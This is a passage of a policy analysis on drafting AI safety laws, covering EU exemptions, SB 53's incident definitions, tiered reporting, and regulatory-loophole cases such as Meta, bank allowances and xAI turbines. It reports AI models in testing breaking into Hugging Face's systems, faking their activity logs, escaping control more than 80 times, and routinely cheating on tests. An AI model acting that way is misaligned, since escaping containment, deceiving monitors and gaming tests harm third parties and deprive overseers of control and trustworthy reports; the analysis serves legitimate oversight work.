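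Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into use, and national authorities should be able to request that document. The database entry, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, must give the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition that the provider relies on. The original form, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also included a list of countries where the system was available and a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, but the amendment deleted these two items.

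Deleting the summary saves providers little work, because they still have to write the full assessment. It also makes outside checks harder, because a journalist will be able to see that a company called its software "preparatory" but not why.

The European exemption is still better designed than New York's definition, because a provider that uses it must identify itself. A regulator can pick names from the database and ask for their assessments, whereas nobody in New York has a list of employers that decided they were exempt. But a provider registers only if it accepts that its system is intended for a listed use, and the provider states that purpose itself. A firm that sells an exam grader as a general writing assistant might never appear in the database. The classification rules for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how often providers will exempt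 themselves or how often they will be wrong.

### Five remedies, applied to dangerous capabilities

Frontier AI law has the same weakness when safeguards depend on what a developer finds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developers choose the thresholds and carry out the assessments. OpenAI has already faced a dispute over what one of its own risk tiers required. A legislature might try to go further with a duty like this made-up one:

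> A large developer that determines that its model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon must secure the model against theft by professional hackers.

A developer doesn't have to secure a model if it never tests the model, or if it tests the model but can't decide what the results mean. Drafters can change the trigger for this duty in at least five ways.

| Remedy | Change to the sample duty | Developer it reaches | Remaining weakness |
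| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective event | The duty starts when training passes 10^26 operations | One that never makes a finding | Covers harmless models too |
| Default coverage | The duty applies unless the developer shows that the model lacks the ability | One that doesn't test, or can't tell | Someone must say how much proof is enough |
| Fixed date | The developer must decide before it first releases the model | One that keeps investigating | Encourages a hurried "no" |
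| Written reasons | The developer must record its tests, results and reasoning | One that decides without evidence | Nobody may read them |
| Filing of negative findings | The developer must send the state any finding that the model is safe | One that keeps a doubtful "no" to itself | The state needs experts to check it |

The event that triggers a duty has to be objective and hard for the developer to postpone. "When training ends" would be a poor choice, because developers often keep refining a model for months and could say that training was still under way. "On release" is easier to check, but a duty that starts on release comes too late to stop anyone stealing the model before then.

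Default coverage changes whether testing makes financial sense. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing the dangerous ability, and securing the model costs $30 million. Under the sample duty, a developer that tests pays $7 million on average, which is the cost of the test plus a fifth of $30 million, while one that doesn't test pays nothing. If the duty covers the model by default, a developer that tests still pays $7 million on average, but one that doesn't test pays $30 million.

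In general, if a test costs c, security costs S and the chance of finding the ability is p, a developer that cares only about money will test when:

c + pS < S

A developer that is almost certain its model is dangerous won't test it, but will have to secure it anyway. This assumes the penalty for ignoring the duty is higher than the cost of obeying it, which would not be true under SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

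Default coverage also gives the developer a $30 million incentive to seek a reassuring result. It might choose easy tests, or make little effort to draw out what the model can do. Written reasons make this easier to detect, especially if the developer must describe how hard it tried and which results counted against its conclusion.

Filing the finding with the state also makes it subject to the state laws' bans on false or misleading statements, which a developer that says nothing doesn't risk breaking. Executives will therefore probably want better evidence before they sign a finding of "no dangerous capability." The state should keep some of these filings confidential, because a detailed account of what a model almost managed to do could help someone misuse it.

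The hardest case is a developer that has tested in good faith and still can't rule the capability out. A model might answer written questions about viruses very well without anyone knowing whether it would help a beginner in a laboratory. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model needed stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out that need. A law could require the same by covering any model whose developer "has not ruled out" the capability.

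Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a model is completely safe. As models improve, a duty worded this way might cover every new one, regardless of its actual risk, and safeguards that block dangerous questions can also block biology students' legitimate ones. The law should therefore state what evidence is enough for an exemption, such as scores below an agency's limits on listed tests. It could also set different defaults for different duties. Protecting a harmless model from theft wastes the developer's money but does the public little harm, whereas keeping a harmless model off the market deprives people of something useful.

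This redraft combines the five remedies:

> A large developer must secure a frontier model against theft by professional hackers from the day the model's training passes 10^26 operations. The developer is exempt once it has filed test results below the agency's limits, with written reasons for relying on them, unless the agency objects within 30 days. Before it first releases the model or uses it for in-house work other than testing, the developer must file either those results or a statement that it has not ruled out the danger.

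A developer that doesn't test its model has to secure it and say openly that it has not ruled the danger out. A developer whose test results are unclear has the same duties, but it isn't barred from releasing the model. A developer with good evidence can drop the extra security after 30 days.

The weak point is that a developer gets the exemption if the agency doesn't respond, just as makers of new chemicals could once go ahead if EPA didn't respond. That seems acceptable while only a few companies train frontier models, provided the agency has the staff to read what they file. If it doesn't, the exemption could instead start only when the agency approves it, but then the agency's delays would hold developers up.

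Exemptions should also expire, because users often find ways to get more capability out of a model after its release, and developers keep improving the models they sell. The drafter could make each exemption expire after six months, or sooner if the developer materially changes the model. The developer would then have to test the model again to keep the exemption.

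## Defining which incidents must be reported

A duty to report incidents also depends on a finding by the developer, who has to decide whether the law covers an event. If the law covers too few events, the state can't learn from the near disasters that go unreported, but if it covers too many, officials may miss the important reports among the trivial ones.

The California Legislature found in SB 53 that authorities need timely reports to stay informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". But most of its definition of a reportable incident covers only harm that has already happened.

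### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the act limits to four kinds:

| Kind | What must have happened | Example that falls outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury | Spies copy the weights, and nobody has been hurt yet |
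| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A model's cyberattack costs businesses $400 million |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | A model breaks into a company's computers but injures nobody |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | A model hides what it did, but the episode says little about catastrophic risk |

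A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief would probably run it in secret, so the developer might never learn that the stolen model had caused an injury. Without that knowledge, the developer would have no duty to report the theft to the state's emergency office.

A loss of control is reportable if it causes even one minor injury. A catastrophe normally requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 deaths materializes only when those deaths occur, though someone could argue that "harm" includes smaller losses from the same kind of event. On the more natural reading, the state would hardly need a report to learn of the event by the time it became reportable.

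Only the deception category can give a warning before anyone is hurt, and it applies only if all its conditions are met. The phrase "materially increased" has no baseline. If an episode raises a developer's estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the risk has doubled but is still small, and the act doesn't specify whether that counts as a material increase.

The developer also has to know what an episode demonstrates before it is required to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that this is backwards, since reports are supposed to produce that knowledge. The reporting form also calls for the reasons the incident qualifies, which a developer that is still unsure can't easily give. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the submissions page of the emergency office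 Cal OES, lists only critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments.

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that amendments meant to satisfy opponents had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The reasons for individual edits are harder to trace. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that month that he couldn't recall many of the details of the late changes.

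### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

Nobody was physically hurt and the financial loss was limited, so the three categories that require harm don't apply, which leaves only the deception category. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the public couldn't yet tell whether the models had tried to hide what they did. The evidence became stronger in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research nonprofit METR reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs.

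The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage, and that most improvements in AI increase the harm a model could do if it went wrong. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. A model's behavior can also be evidence of a greater risk without causing any of the harm. California's courts must construe SB 53 liberally, so a state lawyer would have a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report. A developer could still reject that argument in good faith.

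The statute's only exception for evaluations is in the deception category, and it applies only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". A model that injured someone during a test would still trigger a report. Some press accounts described the exception too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

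OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. A defence lawyer might reply that a hacking test is meant to elicit attempts to get round security, including by deceiving a monitor. But OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, so it is hard to argue that it designed the test to make them escape.

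The state accepted that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible for ordinary breaches, such as a criminal stealing a customer list, but it is a weaker reason not to require a report here, because the developer's own models carried out the attack.

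Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was less satisfied. She said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the act passed.

The reporting gap arose because the legislature wrote a definition that didn't clearly cover the kind of event it wanted to hear about. OpenAI disclosed the event, and the responsible state office agreed that the company had no duty to do so, so the gap can't fairly be blamed on strategic interpretation by OpenAI.

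Even a compulsory report might not have added much. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how well OpenAI had isolated the models, how long it took to notice the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

### More than 80 losses of control

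There were other breaches besides the one in July. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under other laws. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a summary of the complaint by the news agency Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

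If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. The total is a poor measure of how serious they were, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that attacked a company. SB 53 would not have helped the state separate the serious incidents from the minor ones, because OpenAI could lose control of its agents 80 times and not have to report any incident to the emergency office unless it injured someone or met every condition for deception.

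The state also keeps the reports it does receive confidential. California's emergency office must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of them each year from January 2027. New York's first such summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Attempts to amend the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed test, which was conduct that "could bypass" an outside party's security controls "and compromise" that party's confidential information.

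This wording would cover the July incident without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" also brings in some near misses. But because of the "and", the test might not cover an agent that deleted a company's files without reading anything confidential. It also doesn't cover attacks on the developer's own systems, although the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out one of those too. The amendment would also have to require developers to tell the state what they found, because a duty to monitor doesn't oblige them to report.

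Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the proposal could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work". Kimura's objection is much stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting, because a developer that knows what happened can write a short notice with little effort.

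The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the definition does not appear to have changed before the session closed. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills when the legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). According to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026), Newsom was planning another order by early December so that agencies could start preparing to carry out new AI laws before the laws passed.

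### Material cyber incidents and Facebook's missing complaints

American securities law already bases a reporting duty on the word "material". Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company could delay that decision to postpone the deadline, so the rule also requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

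Companies must make these disclosures under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K and can voluntarily disclose other events under Item 8.01. Around 20 companies used Item 1.05 in its first five months, and most said that the incident had not had a material effect or that they didn't yet know whether it had. Investors therefore couldn't tell from the heading whether an incident was serious. In May 2024 the regulator's staff asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material and Item 8.01 for the rest.

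Over the next eight months, only about 10 more companies used the mandatory item, while more than 20 used the voluntary one. These counts are rough, but the monthly total seems to have stayed about the same, so the guidance apparently moved reports from the mandatory item to the voluntary one without reducing their number.

AI law could include a similar second heading for incidents whose importance is still unclear. Listed companies have a reason to file even when they doubt that they must, because investors may sue them for keeping quiet. AI developers have less to fear from keeping quiet, so they may not use a purely voluntary heading much.

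Germany's experience shows how a reporting duty can fail when it is unclear what must be counted. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to act on complaints about illegal content and to publish, every six months, the number they received. For the first half of 2018, YouTube reported about 215,000 complaints, Twitter about 265,000, and Facebook 886.

Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special NetzDG form, which was hard to find. Most people who objected to a post used the ordinary reporting button instead. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures. Facebook replied that the law was unclear.

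AI incidents are even harder to count. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or 700. A developer could also count only the cases that its security team formally investigated and leave out automatic alerts that nobody followed up. A law that requires totals should specify what counts as one incident and which sources the developer must include.

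### How the other AI laws would treat the July incident

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their shorter deadlines apply to the same narrow set of events. They did improve the wording about when the deadline starts.

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. A company might argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition. In Illinois, a 72-hour period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test, but the period can also start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. In both states, a developer that has the facts can't gain time by delaying its decision about whether they amount to an incident.

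A developer that overlooks the facts may still gain time to report, because "learning facts" seems to require that somebody at the company noticed them. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs. A drafter could add "or would have learned with reasonable monitoring", though courts would then have to decide how much monitoring was reasonable.

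The EU's AI Act instead defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines in days, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

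| Question | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must there be harm? | Yes, except for deception | The same | Yes, but a breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts |
| Are near misses covered? | Only some cases of deception | The same | Not by themselves; the code asks for related near misses in a report on a serious incident |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes | Yes | Less clear for a model not yet on the market |
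| When does the clock start? | On discovery | When the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief; in New York, also on a determination | Under the code, when the provider learns that its model was involved |
| What is the deadline? | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Would the July incident count? | The state says no; arguable as deception | Arguable as deception | Arguable under the act; probably under the code |

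New York and Illinois also kept California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July. If they had been, OpenAI could have made the same argument there as in California. New York's new office could close the gap fastest, because it can write rules and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". That phrase seems to let the office require reports of near misses, though a developer might object that it only lets the office consider such requirements, not impose them. The wording "may require additional reports" would have been clearer.

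In Europe, the strongest argument under the act itself would be about data protection. According to Xinhua, the intruders accessed five customer datasets. If these contained personal information, the incident may have involved a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The code fits better because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks, but it binds only companies that sign it. A provider could also object that the act's duties don't extend to a model it has never released.

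The states may also learn about incidents from the regular summaries of developers' risk assessments for internal use. These could mention a breach like July's, but only if the developer made an assessment that covered it. Arnold and Llerena warn that, without minimum requirements for assessments, a duty to share them rewards companies for doing fewer or weaker ones. The states also differ in what officials may do with the summaries. New York's act expressly lets its office pass them to other government bodies, while California's and Illinois's sharing clauses mention incident reports but not the summaries.

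### Reporting more without overwhelming the state

A much wider definition could produce a flood of reports. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, according to Arnold and Llerena. If developers had to send a report each time a model misled them in a test, officials might spend much of their time on minor incidents such as faked screenshots. Engineers would also have to write reports while trying to stop an attack. The emergency office therefore has good reason to want a limit. Ziosi and co-authors include the question of how to sort incident information in their list of California's early design choices.

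But the number of actual escapes looks manageable. If five developers each lost control of agents 80 times a year, the state would receive 400 notices, or about eight a week. One small team could read them if it had the technical knowledge to recognize the worrying ones. At that scale, the state seems unlikely to face the problem that banks created by reporting too many harmless transactions.

Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the burden of a report to the kind of event. A law could require brief notices for a wide range of incidents and detailed reports only for serious ones. Developers could send a short notice while they dealt with the problem and explain it later. They could report less urgent events at regular intervals, giving totals instead of individual accounts.

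A tiered duty might look like this:

| Event | First report | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | To a suitable authority within 24 hours | Full report within 30 days |
| A model enters another person's computer system without permission, or someone steals a model's weights | Short notice to the state within 72 hours | Full report within 30 days |
| A model escapes its test environment but reaches nobody else's system | Short notice within 15 days | Full report if the state asks |
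| Safeguards stop an attempted escape, or a model deceives its developer during a test | Total for each type every three months | Details of any case the state selects |

The July incident would belong in the second row. OpenAI would have had to send a notice within 72 hours of learning that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems, without first deciding whether the models had been deceptive or what the attack implied about catastrophic risk. A test wouldn't count if the system's owner had given the model permission to attack it.

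The developer would still decide which row an incident belonged in, and it might describe a successful escape as one its safeguards had stopped. The state should therefore be able to ask for the records behind any total. It would also help if the law protected developers that send a notice in good faith and later find that nothing serious happened. Otherwise their lawyers may advise them to wait until they are certain.

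A developer that monitors poorly or hardly tests its models will report few attempted escapes. Each report should therefore state how many test runs the developer carried out and how many it monitored. Eighty losses of control in a thousand runs would suggest a very different problem from eighty in ten million.

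## Defining the regulated conduct and its exceptions

A legal duty applies to defined conduct, such as "deploying" a model, and usually has exceptions. To avoid the duty, a firm can call its conduct something else, just as a developer can report a successful escape as a failed one. It can also rearrange the work until an exception seems to fit. Companies have used such readings of privacy, banking and pollution law to gain time, from a year to more than a decade.

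### Meta's contract for advertising

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is the person's consent, which must be freely given and easy to withdraw. Another is that the use is "necessary for the performance of a contract" with that person. For example, an online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, so it doesn't have to ask for consent to use it.

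Meta, then called Facebook, had relied on consent for personalised advertising. Simmons & Simmons' *A busy start to the year for the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2023) explains that Meta changed its terms before the GDPR took effect so that it could rely on a contract instead. Users had to accept the new terms to keep using the service. An Austrian Facebook user and a Belgian Instagram user complained on the day the regulation took effect, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023).

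Meta's best argument was that Facebook offers a personalised service funded by personalised advertising, so the advertising is part of its contract with users. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, accepted the contract as a legal ground for the advertising in a draft decision. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which represents all of them, settled the dispute in December 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta fined 390 million for unlawful processing of personal data* quotes the Board's chair as saying that the advertising was "not necessary for the performance of an alleged contract". The Irish regulator then fined Meta €390 million, little more than a day of the company's worldwide revenue that year, and gave it three months to comply.

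Meta still didn't ask for consent. In April 2023 it moved to a third ground, "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data for its own purposes unless the person's rights outweigh them. Megan Whitaker, of the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that Norway's regulator urged Ireland to ban this temporarily. In July the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a German case, that data use is necessary for a contract only if the company can't deliver the main thing it promised without using the data. It isn't enough that the contract mentions the use or that the company finds it helpful.

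Meta began offering Europeans a choice between consent and a paid subscription in November 2023, five and a half years after the GDPR took effect. In April 2025, the European Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act over that choice.

The court clarified the word "necessary" by asking whether people could use Facebook without personalised advertising. Outsiders can examine that question, unlike the one it replaced, which was about Meta's business model. The drafters could have written the court's test into the exception.

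### Bankers' "role-based allowances"

From 2014, an EU directive limited the bonuses of bankers whose work could put their bank at risk. Variable pay could not exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agreed. Banks responded by inventing payments called role-based allowances and counting them as fixed pay.

Take a banker who earned €2 million before the cap, three-quarters of it as a bonus. With an allowance, the bank can pay the same total under either limit:

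| | Salary | Allowance | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cap | €500,000 | None | €1,500,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Cap of 200% | €500,000 | €167,000 | €1,333,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Cap of 100% | €500,000 | €500,000 | €1,000,000 | €2,000,000 |

The banks pointed out that they based the allowances on a person's role, not performance, which was how the directive distinguished fixed from variable pay. They also had a prudential argument. A bank that raises salaries can't easily lower them in a bad year, and HSF Kramer's *The EBA clamp down on role-based allowances* (2014) says banks designed the allowances to reduce that risk.

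But the same flexibility made the allowances look like bonuses. The European Banking Authority's *EBA Report on Remuneration and Allowances* (2014) found that banks usually granted them for a year at first and could reduce or cancel most of them at will. Staff who gave notice often lost them. A banker might therefore take extra risks in a downturn to keep an allowance, the behaviour the cap was meant to discourage.

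The European Banking Authority's press release *EBA discloses probe into EU bankers allowances* (2014) counted 39 institutions that used role-based or "market-value" allowances. The report shows that the count came from four national regulators. A market-value allowance tops up the pay of staff posted to a country where the same job pays more, and the authority saw no problem with it. Fewer than 39 banks in this sample therefore probably avoided the cap, though banks elsewhere may have done so too.

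The European Banking Authority's *Opinion on the Use of Allowances* (2014) said that an allowance counted as fixed only if its amount and conditions were set in advance and known to staff. It also had to last as long as the person held the role, give no incentive to take risks, and be irrevocable. National regulators had until the end of 2014 to make banks comply. According to *EBA updates on remuneration practices and the use of allowances* (2015), the changes in most cases affected only pay for 2015, which gave many banks an extra year.

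No court ruled on the question, and banks could still pay allowances that met the conditions. Britain's financial regulators, the PRA and FCA, removed the cap from 31 October 2023, although one respondent to their consultation had suggested ending role-based allowances instead. The regulators said the cap had pushed up salaries and allowances, which a bank couldn't cut or claw back after misconduct came to light. The banks' objection to the cap therefore had some merit, but a payment they could cancel at any time still wasn't "fixed".

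### "Routine maintenance" at power stations

The US Clean Air Act requires modern pollution controls on new power stations. An existing station needs them only if its owner modifies it, which the act defines as making "any physical change", or a change in operation, that increases emissions. Taken literally, this could cover replacing a worn pipe if the station then ran for more hours and emitted more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement", but did not define "routine".

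Many owners of old coal plants replaced large sections of their boilers and called the work routine. They argued that utilities across the country did the same work, and that EPA had known about it for years without objecting. EPA looked instead at each project's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. Under that approach, a job done once or twice in a boiler's life isn't routine for that boiler, however many companies do it. A federal appeals court accepted EPA's approach in 1990, and the government began a series of lawsuits against utilities in 1999.

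In 2003 EPA tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a cost threshold. The rule would have let owners replace parts with equivalent ones if the project cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit, and if the unit kept its basic design and stayed within its existing emission limits. This offered owners the certainty they had asked for, but it would have allowed a $200 million project on a unit that would cost $1 billion to replace, and another project later. The unit might then run for many more years and emit more than it had before the work, without new controls.

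New York and other states sued. The federal appeals court in Washington suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in *New York v. EPA* (2006). The judges held that Congress meant the word "any" in "any physical change" literally. EPA could ignore trivial changes, but it could not exempt large projects that increased emissions. The uncertain case-by-case test therefore remained in force.

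The number failed because it measured cost, while the statute regulates emissions. A precise exception based on emissions before and after the work might have survived and would have been harder to exploit.

Enforcement in this field was slow. The utility Ameren replaced major boiler parts at its Rush Island plant in Missouri in 2007 and 2010 without the permits that modified plants need. The government sued in 2011, and a court ruled against Ameren in 2017. The plant ran until 2024 and closed without ever installing the sulphur controls that the court had ordered.

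### Protecting diesel engines

A 2007 EU regulation bans "defeat devices", which make a car's emission controls less effective in normal use. But a carmaker may use one if it is "justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation of the vehicle.

Volkswagen's best-known defeat device, which American authorities exposed in 2015, detected the laboratory test and reduced pollution only during the test. The exception mattered more for "thermal windows", which many diesel makers used. Diesel engines can produce less nitrogen oxide by feeding some exhaust gas back into the cylinders. In one Volkswagen design, this system worked fully only when the outside air was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. The official test took place in a warm laboratory, so the car passed.

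The carmakers had a real engineering argument. In cold air, soot and moisture can clog the valve that recirculates exhaust gas, and a stuck valve can damage the engine. National authorities had also approved the cars. The regulation didn't specify how serious or imminent the damage had to be.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that the exception doesn't cover ordinary ageing and clogging. In July 2022 it added that a thermal window is lawful only if it prevents an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger the driver, and only if no other technical solution was available when the authorities approved it. Even then, a carmaker can't use a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal European conditions, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

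By then, carmakers had been selling cars under the regulation's emission limits for almost 13 years. The litigation is now about compensation. In August 2025 the court ruled that official approval of a car doesn't by itself protect its maker from claims, though national courts may cap compensation at 15% of the price if that is adequate. A trial of sample claims against five carmakers opened in London in October 2025. The wider litigation involves about 1.6 million owners. The carmakers deny wrongdoing.

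The EU had already begun to fix its rules in 2016, when it required carmakers to declare such strategies to the approving authority and justify them. It also introduced on-road pollution tests, which are harder to pass with emission controls that work only in warm weather.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, needed electricity for its Memphis data centres faster than the grid could supply it. It began running gas turbines in Memphis in 2024 without air permits. Local officials treated turbines that stayed for less than a year as exempt, and in July 2025 they issued a permit for 15 of them.

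xAI then built a larger plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the state's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI's best argument is that it relied on this advice from the responsible authority.

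The exemption sensibly spares a contractor who moves a generator between building sites from needing a new permit at each one. But the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says xAI had installed at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with 495 megawatts of capacity, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP sued that month under a provision that lets private groups enforce the Clean Air Act.

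The federal government has been inconsistent. EPA stated in January 2026 that turbines like these need permits even if they are portable or temporary. Yet Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports that the Justice Department later tried to take over the NAACP's case to end it. The court rejected that attempt on 19 October 2026.

Eleven days later Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that this didn't bind the court. The plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. When she ruled, the first Southaven turbines had been in place for up to 14 months.

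The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum is about $45 million a year if the whole plant counts as one violation, or about $1.2 billion if each of the 27 turbines counts separately. The regulator's advice gives xAI a fair reason to ask for a lower penalty, but it doesn't reduce the pollution the permit system exists to control.

### Why the exceptions were easy to use

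| Case | Words the firm relied on | Time gained | Who rejected its reading | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | "Necessary" for a contract | Five years, then seven months on another ground | EU privacy regulators and the Court of Justice | The company must be unable to deliver the service otherwise |
| Banks | "Fixed" pay | About a year | European Banking Authority; no court | Pay must be permanent and impossible to revoke |
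| Coal plants | "Routine" maintenance | 14 to 17 years at Rush Island | Federal courts | Judge each project on five factors |
| Diesel cars | "Protecting the engine" | Almost 13 years | Court of Justice | Immediate danger only; declare devices before approval |
| xAI | "Mobile" and "temporary" | About a year in Memphis; up to 14 months in Mississippi before the ruling | A federal judge, at an early stage | Still before the court |

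Each firm relied on a word that described the purpose or character of its conduct. A firm could assert that purpose or character more easily than an official could disprove it. The successful fixes mostly depended on facts that an official can check, such as whether a bank has kept the right to cancel an allowance, or at what temperature a car's emission controls switch off.

Four of the exceptions had no time limit. The turbine exemption did, but a company could run a power station for most of a year before reaching it. Under federal rules, an owner can't restart the 12-month period by replacing a portable engine with another that does the same job, because the time both engines spend at the site counts towards it.

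Most of the firms could rely on an exception without first getting permission. The carmakers did need approval, but the authorities could approve a car without knowing how its software behaved in cold weather. xAI had a regulator's opinion that a court later rejected. Prior approval is therefore useful only if the official has the relevant facts and the power to decide.

All five exceptions could also cover normal operation. Meta applied its contract to every user, and a thermal window could reduce emission controls for most of the year in northern Europe. A drafter can test for this problem by assuming that every firm uses an exception as much as its wording allows, then checking what is left of the duty.

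These tests give mixed results for California's SB 53, whose definitions New York and Illinois largely share:

| Term or exception in SB 53 | Does it depend on the developer's purpose or judgement? | Time limit | Prior approval | Could it cover normal business? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access for the "primary purpose" of evaluation | Yes | None | None | Yes, through a large preview |
| Internal use, which is not "deployment" | Mostly no | None | None | Yes |
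| "Substantially modified" model | Yes | None | None | Yes, through many small updates |
| Publicly accessible information | Partly | None | None | Possibly |
| Good-faith statements | Partly; they must also be reasonable | None | None | Unlikely |
| Redactions "necessary" to protect secrets | Yes | None on the redaction itself | None | Yes |

### Deployment and previews

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Under the California Legislature's definition, deploying a model means giving a third party access to it. Access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model doesn't count.

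Some exception is necessary, because outside experts need to test a model before its release and a large developer's report has to summarise its risk assessments. But suppose an invented developer, Alder, opens a "research preview" to 200,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, for a total of $4 million a month. Alder studies how they use the model and says the preview's primary purpose is evaluation.

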